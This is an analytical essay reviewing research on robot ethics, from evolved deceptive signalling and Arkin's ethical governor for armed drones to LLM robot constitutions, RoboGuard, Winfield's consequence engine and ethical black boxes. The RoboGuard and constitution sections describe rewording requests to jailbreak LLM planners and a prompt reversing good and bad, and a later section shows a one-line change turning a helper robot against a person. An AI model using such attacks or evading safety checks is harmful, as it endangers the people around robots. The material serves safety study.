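Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated 100 colonies of ten robots over 500 generations. Each arena was 3 metres square and contained a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. A network with 30 adjustable connections controlled each robot's two tracks and a blue lamp that the others could see. Only eight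 robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away.

The team used colonies of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and had the program select either the best individuals or the best colonies. It repeated each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with colonies whose lamps did not work.

In three of the combinations, useful signals evolved and the colonies collected more food than colonies without lamps. When the robots were identical and the program selected whole colonies, the robots lit up near the food in 12 of the 20 repetitions and near the poison in the other eight. Signalling food led to a higher average score, about 260 against 197 for signalling poison. But none of the eight populations that signalled poison switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signals alone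 would only have confused the others.

When the robots were unrelated and the program selected individuals, they evolved to light up away from the food. The others still tended to approach the light, and the colonies did worse than they would have without lamps. According to the team, the robots flashed at random in early generations, but most of the light came from the food because they gathered there, so approaching light helped a robot find food. Once the others followed the light, a robot could gain by shining its lamp away from the food.

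Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this competitive case more closely. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food, although 11.2 per cent still did so more than half the time. Concealment never became complete because, as the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, and those that revealed the food lost less.

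Other experiments tested generosity. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, had groups of eight simulated robots push food items to a wall. One output of each robot's network determined whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. The biologist William Hamilton had predicted in 1964 that altruism spreads when

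*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the giver, *b* the benefit to the receivers and *r* their genetic relatedness. If keeping an item is worth 1 point and sharing it gives the others 2 points in total, robots should share at a relatedness of 0.75, because 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. They should not share at 0.25, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The team tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, using 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller.

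*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an experiment in which robots pushed small and large tokens. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it. A large token needed at least two robots to push it and earned one point for each of the ten robots in the group. Two robots therefore produced 10 points by pushing a large token together, but only 2 by pushing one small token each. Groups of identical robots mostly pushed the large tokens, while unrelated robots specialised in the small ones. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), unrelated partners helped each other even less than they would have by chance.

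### Whether the evolved conduct is moral

These experiments are good evidence that controllers with a few dozen connections can produce conduct that looks generous or dishonest. The agreement with Hamilton's rule is especially convincing because it held across all 25 combinations.

Floreano and Keller define altruism purely by its results, as an act that helps another and leaves the one who performs it worse off. By that definition the robots were altruistic. But a sharing robot would also have shared food that harmed the others, because nothing in its network represented their welfare. A robot that lit up in the wrong place had no information about how the others would interpret the light. The robots fell short even of functional morality, a lower standard than full moral agency, because they did not check their actions for possible harm.

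The more important finding for a designer is that the same bodies and networks produced honest or misleading signals depending on whose points counted. If a warehouse company trained its robots on the output of the whole fleet, they might well learn to help each other. But unless the score also included the people working there, the robots could learn to block a worker's path to let another robot through. Deciding who counts is a moral decision that the designer has to make from the top down.

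Evolved conduct may also fail in a new environment. Floreano and Keller warn that robots often come to rely on quirks of the environment they evolved in and do much worse without them. This is a good reason to check a learned controller's actions against explicit rules, as Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, Arkin, who steered robots by adding vectors, built a prototype "ethical governor" with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. The ethical governor sits between the robot's controller and its motors and weapons, much like a safety filter against collisions. It examines only proposed attacks, and it can be added to a planning robot or a purely reactive one.

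Its rules are logical statements of two types: prohibitions, which define when an attack is forbidden (for example, if the target is near a cultural landmark), and obligations, which define when the mission requires one. A long-term store holds rules from the laws of war and can be changed only with permission from two people, while a short-term store holds rules for a particular mission.

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

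1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
2. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. If no obligation applies, it also blocks the attack.
4. Otherwise, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination expected to cause the least harm to bystanders. If even this is too much for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

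The default is therefore not to fire. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the planner, which can look for another course of action.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. They were inside the permitted zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the rules for this target allowed limited harm to bystanders.

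The scenarios show that the program applies its rules in the right order, but they don't test whether a drone could supply it with true statements, because the simulator identified the soldiers, the convoy and the taxi. The weapon data and the limits on acceptable harm were also hypothetical. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption.

### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's replies

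Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and a leading critic of autonomous weapons, disputed this assumption. He argued that sensors may detect a person but cannot reliably distinguish a fighter from a civilian. The law does not define a civilian in a way that a program could apply, and soldiers rely on their understanding of what people are doing and why. He also objected that no formula can determine how many civilian deaths a military advantage is worth, and that nobody can hold a robot responsible for a wrong decision.

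An invented example shows how serious the identification problem is. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters. Its recognition program correctly flags 9 of the fighters and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the civilians, or about 20 people. More than two thirds of the people it flags are civilians. The governor receives the same statement about each flagged person, so its logic cannot correct the errors.

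Arkin's standard for armed robots was the conduct of human soldiers, who also misidentify people and sometimes commit crimes. A robot does not have to shoot first to save its own life, and it does not act out of fear or revenge. It can combine data from more sensors than a soldier can, and it could report violations by its own side. Arkin expected the robots to do narrow jobs alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium on using them until they met the standard.

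This standard is reasonable in principle, but applying it requires error rates for soldiers and robots in the same conditions, and the two scenarios provide neither. A robot's lack of anger also doesn't help it recognise a farmer carrying a tool. Sharkey's objection about identification is therefore the stronger argument against relying on the 2009 design, although better sensors and recognition could weaken it. His objections about responsibility and weighing lives would remain even if identification were perfect.

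Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the architecture. He told Robohub that he believed it could also be applied to service robots, and that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

### Robot constitutions

The governor's rules had to be in formal logic. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall that in 2009 roboticists still gave a simple reason for not building in Asimov's laws: "they are in English". Language models have largely removed that obstacle. Sermanet's team puts a list of written rules, called a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt, and the model then checks whether a proposed instruction breaks any of them.

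They also had a model write such rules. Given photographs of ordinary homes and offices, the model proposed a hazard to add, such as a small child next to the robot, and suggested good and bad actions for the altered scene. It then wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. The team used another procedure to find situations in which a rule gave the wrong answer and to amend the rule. They call this bottom-up because the rules come from examples, though the robot still receives them as a written code.

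To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which asks whether an action is undesirable in a given situation. Its questions come from the altered photographs, hospital reports of real injuries, and moral dilemmas. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements. The team also repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

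| Rules in the prompt | Normal test | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten automatic amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The team's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two results in the last row. In the normal test, the best constitution in the table improved the score by only about four points. The scores are based on 1,140 human judgements, so chance alone could shift one by about two points either way, and choosing the best of 339 constitutions makes it look better than it is. The model without rules was also asked a slightly different question, whether the action was undesirable instead of whether it broke the constitution. Most of the model's good judgement evidently came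 from its training.

The constitutions helped much more in the reversed test, but that attack was mild because the prompt that reversed good and bad also told the model to keep strictly to its constitution. A real attacker would be unlikely to include that instruction. The best constitution is also nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, so it is hard for people to review.

Written rules also need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule required it to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard that classification as a moral judgement on which people disagree. They propose running the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, but they did not build one.

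### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a checker of this kind for a wheeled robot that a language model directs. A second language model takes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and the robot's current map of places and objects, and turns them into precise restrictions, such as "never go to region 4" when a person is standing there. A finite-state machine then checks the proposed plan step by step and rejects it if it breaks a restriction. The second model never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot prompt it to ignore the rules.

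The team tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful requests, ten versions each of seven tasks such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. The planning model refused almost all the plainly worded requests. When the requests were reworded to get around its refusals, it produced unsafe plans in 92.3 per cent of simulated cases, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 per cent. Even when the attacking program had access to RoboGuard's internal state, only 5.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

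On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, but with so few requests, its true failure rate could still be around 8 per cent. RoboGuard's restrictions also changed as the robot explored. When the robot was told to find someone and run into them, RoboGuard at first let it search because there was nobody on its map. Once it detected a person, RoboGuard added a restriction and blocked the approach.

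Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot's plan will always satisfy the restrictions. As with a collision filter, the proof depends on its assumptions. The failures occurred when the second model wrote unsuitable restrictions, for instance because it did not recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. An inaccurate map would also make the check unreliable. When the team stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing restrictions, the share of attacks that succeeded in the office tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

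Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones would probably interpret scenes better. The need to interpret them would remain.

### Is a rule-checker still a simple layer?

RoboGuard's finite-state machine is as simple as one of Brooks's modules, and engineers can examine all its states. But the language model that writes the restrictions depends on a central map and is too slow to stop an arm that is about to hit someone, and nobody can check all its possible answers. RoboGuard checks plans such as "go to the kitchen", so if a child runs into the kitchen after the plan has passed, the robot still needs a reflex to stop. That reflex alone would not prevent the robot from slowly handing the child a knife.

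A checker is most useful when it misses different dangers from the planner. If each independently misses 10 per cent of dangers, only 1 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the checker adds nothing. RoboGuard used the same model, GPT-4o, for planning and checking. Keeping the user's instructions away from the checker protects it from manipulation, but the plan still passes if neither copy of the model recognises a hammer as a weapon.

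These checkers also leave out the half of the First Law that forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction. The ethical governor, the proposed safety brain and RoboGuard each check an action proposed by another part of the controller. Even the governor's obligations only help decide whether a proposed attack may go ahead. If the robot stands still while a toddler crawls towards the stairs, there is no proposed action to check. To step in, the robot would have to predict what will happen if it does nothing.

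## Letting the robot predict the consequences of its actions

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small robot that can compare the results of acting with those of doing nothing. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave it a consequence engine, a simulator that predicts the result of each possible action before the robot chooses one.

### How the consequence engine works

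The robot has an ordinary reactive controller that can drive to a point, go straight, stop and turn away from obstacles. The engine runs alongside it, and the robot can still move around without it. Every half second, the engine goes through these steps:

1. It copies the positions and headings of the robot and any people nearby into the simulator, which already contains the hazards.
2. It picks one action the robot could take next and simulates the following ten seconds.
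3. It scores the danger to the robot and to each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It repeats this for all the other actions.
5. It compares the scores and passes the result to the controller, which carries out a permitted action.

Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot has four options, and a slow collision counts as 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
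|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine permits the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it permits only the actions that are least dangerous for the person. Here the robot has to move ahead and to the right, bumping into the person. If the person weren't there, it could go left or stand still.

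The table has a row for standing still, so the engine, unlike the ethical governor and RoboGuard, can reject doing nothing. In Robohub's *On internal models consequence engines and popperian creatures*, Winfield stresses that the engine only rules out actions, but ruling out three of four options in effect determines what the robot does.

### Three trials with a hole

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other e-pucks, standing in for people, avoided obstacles by reflex but had no information about the hole. Overhead cameras tracked all the robots, and a laptop ran the simulator. The engine tested a grid of 30 points that the robot could drive to and scored each one by adding a pull towards the robot's goal and a stronger pull towards anyone in danger.

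In the first trial, the robot was alone and the hole lay between it and its goal. It drove around the hole every time.

In the second trial, a stand-in drove towards the hole. The robot left its route and moved into the stand-in's path. The stand-in turned aside by reflex, and the robot continued to its goal. This worked in every run, although the team does not give the number of runs. The rescue depended on that reflex, whereas a person might step around the robot and carry on towards the hole.

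In the third trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued both of them 3 times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explains that there was enough time to rescue one, but that the robot sometimes "dithers".

The engine started afresh every half second, with no record of its last choice. When the two stand-ins were in almost equal danger, a tiny difference in position could make the robot switch from one to the other. The robot could travel at most 5 centimetres between updates, and in that time both stand-ins moved 3.5 centimetres nearer the hole. When the robot turned back and forth, it got little closer to either. The robot succeeded when small differences between runs made the engine detect one danger clearly before the other.

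Starting afresh also has an advantage, because each update corrects the simulator's predictions. These assume that everyone moves in a straight line, which is never quite true. The engine could have kept this advantage and avoided the dithering by updating the positions while storing its last choice.

The team added no rule for choosing between the stand-ins because it thought ethicists should decide that. This is a good reason not to rank people by importance, but the robot could have picked a stand-in at random and stuck to that choice without ranking anyone. It would then probably have rescued at least one stand-in in nearly every run. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that the robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* break ties this way.

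### The same idea on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the same method to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One NAO stood in for a person, and another had an "ethical layer" containing the simulator. The arena had two tables, one of which the program treated as dangerous. The layer tested at most five destinations: the two tables and three points on the stand-in's predicted path.

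It scored safety with the formula

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the predicted final distance from the dangerous table in metres. The score is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If an action would leave the stand-in with a score of 0.75 or less, which means within about 36 centimetres of the table, only the stand-in's safety counted. Otherwise, the layer considered the robot's own safety and whether it was obeying an order.

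In four experiments, the robot followed the ranking of Asimov's laws. It avoided the dangerous table when it had no orders, but walked to it when ordered to. It blocked the stand-in's path to the table, even though this brought the robot closer to danger. When ordered to go elsewhere, it blocked the stand-in before carrying out the order.

To prevent needless switching, the layer changed the robot's action only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. As written, this rule could make matters worse if two people were in danger, a case none of the experiments tested. Rescuing either person would score about the same, so neither option would lead by 0.2 and the robot would continue its current action.

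### Rules that people can read

A single score can hide the reason for a decision. If one action scores 0.9 and another 0.7, the numbers alone do not tell an investigator whether the difference came from the person's safety or the robot's. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore replaced the score with a list of comparisons, in order of priority:

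1. Prefer the action that keeps the person further from danger.
2. If there is no important difference, prefer the action that comes closer to carrying out the person's order.
3. If there is still none, prefer the action that keeps the robot further from danger.
4. If the actions are still tied, prefer a longer wait at the meeting point when the person is far from danger, and a shorter walk when the person is close to it.

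The fourth rule is practical. Waiting allows for errors in the predicted walking times, and a shorter walk makes a humanoid less likely to fall over.

Two actions tie on a rule if both meet its threshold. Suppose the first rule protects the person's safety, and its threshold is 1.5 metres from danger. One action obeys an order but leaves the person 0.6 metres from danger, and another disobeys the order but leaves the person 1.8 metres away. Only the second action meets the threshold, so the robot chooses it and can log that reason in one sentence.

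The team also added a planner. The layer first tests the actions that the controller proposes. If all of them leave the person in danger, the planner generates three points where the robot could intercept the person. The controller therefore does not have to propose every possible rescue.

Bremner and colleagues repeated the four NAO experiments, added a fifth to test the waiting rule, and reported one representative trial of each. The robot intercepted the stand-in on its path when it used the rule, but without it, errors in the predicted walking times caused the robot to approach the stand-in from the side.

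They then used a model checker to verify that the program always follows its first three rules. With two possible actions, the program had 1,192 states and each check took less than a minute. With three, the team stopped the checker after a week. It finished only after the team added assumptions, such as that action A is safer than C if A is safer than B and B is safer than C. The program then had about 1.7 million states and each check took roughly three days.

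In the rescue experiments, the robot chose among five actions, a case the checker did not cover. The proof probably extends to five actions because the program compares them in pairs. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove only that the robot acts for the right reasons, not that it does the right thing. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop before the hole, the program can follow every rule and still let the person fall.

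Their method does reduce one source of error by automatically translating the robot's decision code for the checker. For *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had rewritten the e-puck's engine in other languages and verified that version on a five-by-five grid. Bremner and colleagues report that the probabilities calculated from this work differed greatly from the results of the e-puck experiments.

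### Turning the robot against the person

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), also by Vanderelst and Winfield, shows how easily someone could misuse such a robot. In the paper's hypothetical shell game, a robot that can see through the cups helps a person guess which one hides a ball. In the laboratory, two NAOs played the person and the helper, and two marked spots on the floor served as buttons. Only the helper's program specified which button was correct.

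The helper robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. Its simulator assumed that the person would go wherever the robot pointed. The layer then scored how far the person and the robot would each end up from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield changed the one line of code that determined how these scores counted.

| Version | What the robot tried to maximise | What it did |
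|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Pointed to the correct button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | The person's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the correct one |

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield supported building ethical robots, as long as laws prevented their misuse. In the 2018 version, they concluded that the risks raise "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. A manufacturer might secretly program a robot to exploit its users, and a user or technician might choose harmful settings. They thought hacking was the most serious risk, because an attacker could change the rules of a whole fleet of cars at once. Encryption would help, but a determined attacker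 could steal the keys.

The experiment shows that changing one line can reverse the robot's conduct, but it does not justify the stronger conclusion. The aggressive robot was effective because it could predict what the person would do. A driverless car needs to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid hitting them, whether or not it has ethical rules, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too. Vanderelst and Winfield concede that hackers can also attack robots that have no explicit ethics. They argue that these robots are far harder to turn into weapons, but they did not test this.

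Removing the ethical layer would also stop the robot from rescuing anyone. It might be better to keep the scoring rule where remote updates can't change it and put a separate safety filter between the layer and the motors. The filter would stop a hacked car from driving into someone, but it wouldn't stop the aggressive NAO, which did its harm by pointing.

### What prediction costs

The number of actions an engine can test is

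simulator speed × time between updates / time simulated per action.

The e-puck's simulator ran 600 times faster than real time, so the engine could test 600 × 0.5 / 10 = 30 actions. With a more detailed simulator that ran 20 times faster than real time, it could test only one. Planning two steps ahead, such as leading a child away from the stairs and then closing the gate, would mean testing 900 combinations instead of 30 actions.

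The experiments also gave the robots plenty of time. The NAO's ethical layer ran about once a second, and the stand-in moved 3 centimetres between updates. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 50 times that distance in the same time.

A simulator can also be wrong about what people intend. Bremner's simulator assumes that the person does not know which objects are dangerous. That is reasonable for a toddler walking towards a hot stove, but a cook may be on the way to turn it off, and a robot that blocks the cook could cause a fire.

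The danger scores are moral judgements too. In the table for the hole, a collision counts as 4 and a fall as 10, and the engine treats its predictions as certain. If the person instead had only a 30 per cent chance of falling, the average danger would be 3, less than the 4 for a collision, so the robot should leave the person alone. With these scores, bumping into someone is justified only if the chance of a fall is above 40 per cent. If the designer scored a collision as 2, the robot would intervene at anything above 20 per cent and would bump into many more people who would have stopped by themselves.

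### Predicting harm with learned world models

The e-puck's designers programmed the hole into its simulator by hand. Many researchers now instead train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next list.

A latent safety filter uses these predictions to decide when to overrule the robot. *AnySafe* (2025) describes its two parts. One estimates how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid, and the other is a fallback policy that steers it away. Both learn from sequences that the world model generates, so much of the simulation happens during training and there is less to calculate while the robot is working. Gat assigned predictions to the slow top layer of a controller, but these filters use them in the fast layer. In *AnySafe*, the user can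 show the filter an image of the outcome to avoid.

Such a filter can also prevent harm caused by inaction. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot has to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheats, and early enough to allow for the melting that continues afterwards. The wax overheats if the robot does nothing, so the filter has to make it act. Ordinary images do not show heat directly, so the researchers tested the filter with an ordinary camera alone and with an added infrared camera. In another task, the camera could detect a spill but not whether a bottle was full beforehand, so they added touch sensing.

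If a full bottle and an empty one produce the same latent state, the filter must either let the robot tip both and risk a spill, or block both and prevent a harmless action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how many safe actions a filter has to block for this reason. Programming the filter more carefully cannot solve the problem, because the latent state does not contain the information needed to distinguish the bottles.

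*When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that a world model may also predict a harmless result for a dangerous action, so that the filter intervenes too late. It proposes a filter that compares recent predictions with what happened. As the errors grow, the filter allows for a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst one. For example, if a value below 0 means that failure is unavoidable, a prediction of 0.3 seems safe. But if recent errors mean that the true value could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, the filter should intervene. This works for errors that build up over time, but a first mistake about a rare event comes without warning.

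### Finding out what went wrong

When a prediction fails and someone gets hurt, investigators need to reconstruct the robot's decision. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor readings and the robot's internal status. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022) reports that their project had built and tested such recorders, including one for the e-puck.

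*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses a fictional accident to show how investigators might use a robot's data recorder. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera was producing faulty data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The investigators recommend a backup connection through the mobile phone network and automatic alerts to an engineer.

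The case shows that a recorder is useful but not sufficient, since only the cleaner could explain the damaged sensors. It also doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the failure. Winfield and colleagues want robot investigations to follow aviation, where investigators may use their evidence only to improve safety, so that witnesses speak openly. Winfield and Jirotka, however, presented the black box as essential for establishing responsibility. Lawmakers would have to decide whether courts can use the recordings. Vanderelst and Winfield insist that people are always responsible, because robots are tools.

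How much a recorder can explain depends on the controller. Suppose a robot failed to stop someone from walking into a hole:

| | Finite-state modules | Consequence engine | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Messages, states and timers | Each action tested, its predicted result and the rule applied | Sensor data, commands and the exact version of the network |
| What investigators can find out | Which module's command reached the motors | Whether the prediction, the scores or the list of actions was at fault | Whether the same input produces the same command again |
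| What remains difficult | How the modules produced the result together | Whether the simulator's assumptions about people were reasonable | Why the network produced that command |

A log of finite-state modules is precise but can be very long. If all 57 modules of Genghis sent messages at full speed, they would produce about 85,000 a minute.

The consequence engine gives the most direct explanation of a single decision. Winfield's team discovered the dithering by studying videos, but a log of the scores would have shown the preferred rescue changing from one update to the next. Bremner's version also records the robot's beliefs and the rules it applied.

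Bremner and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to extract such explanations from neural networks. Investigators can still run the recorded images through the network with the person removed and check whether the command changes. This can show that the person made no difference to the robot's movement, but not whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them and gave the danger too little weight.
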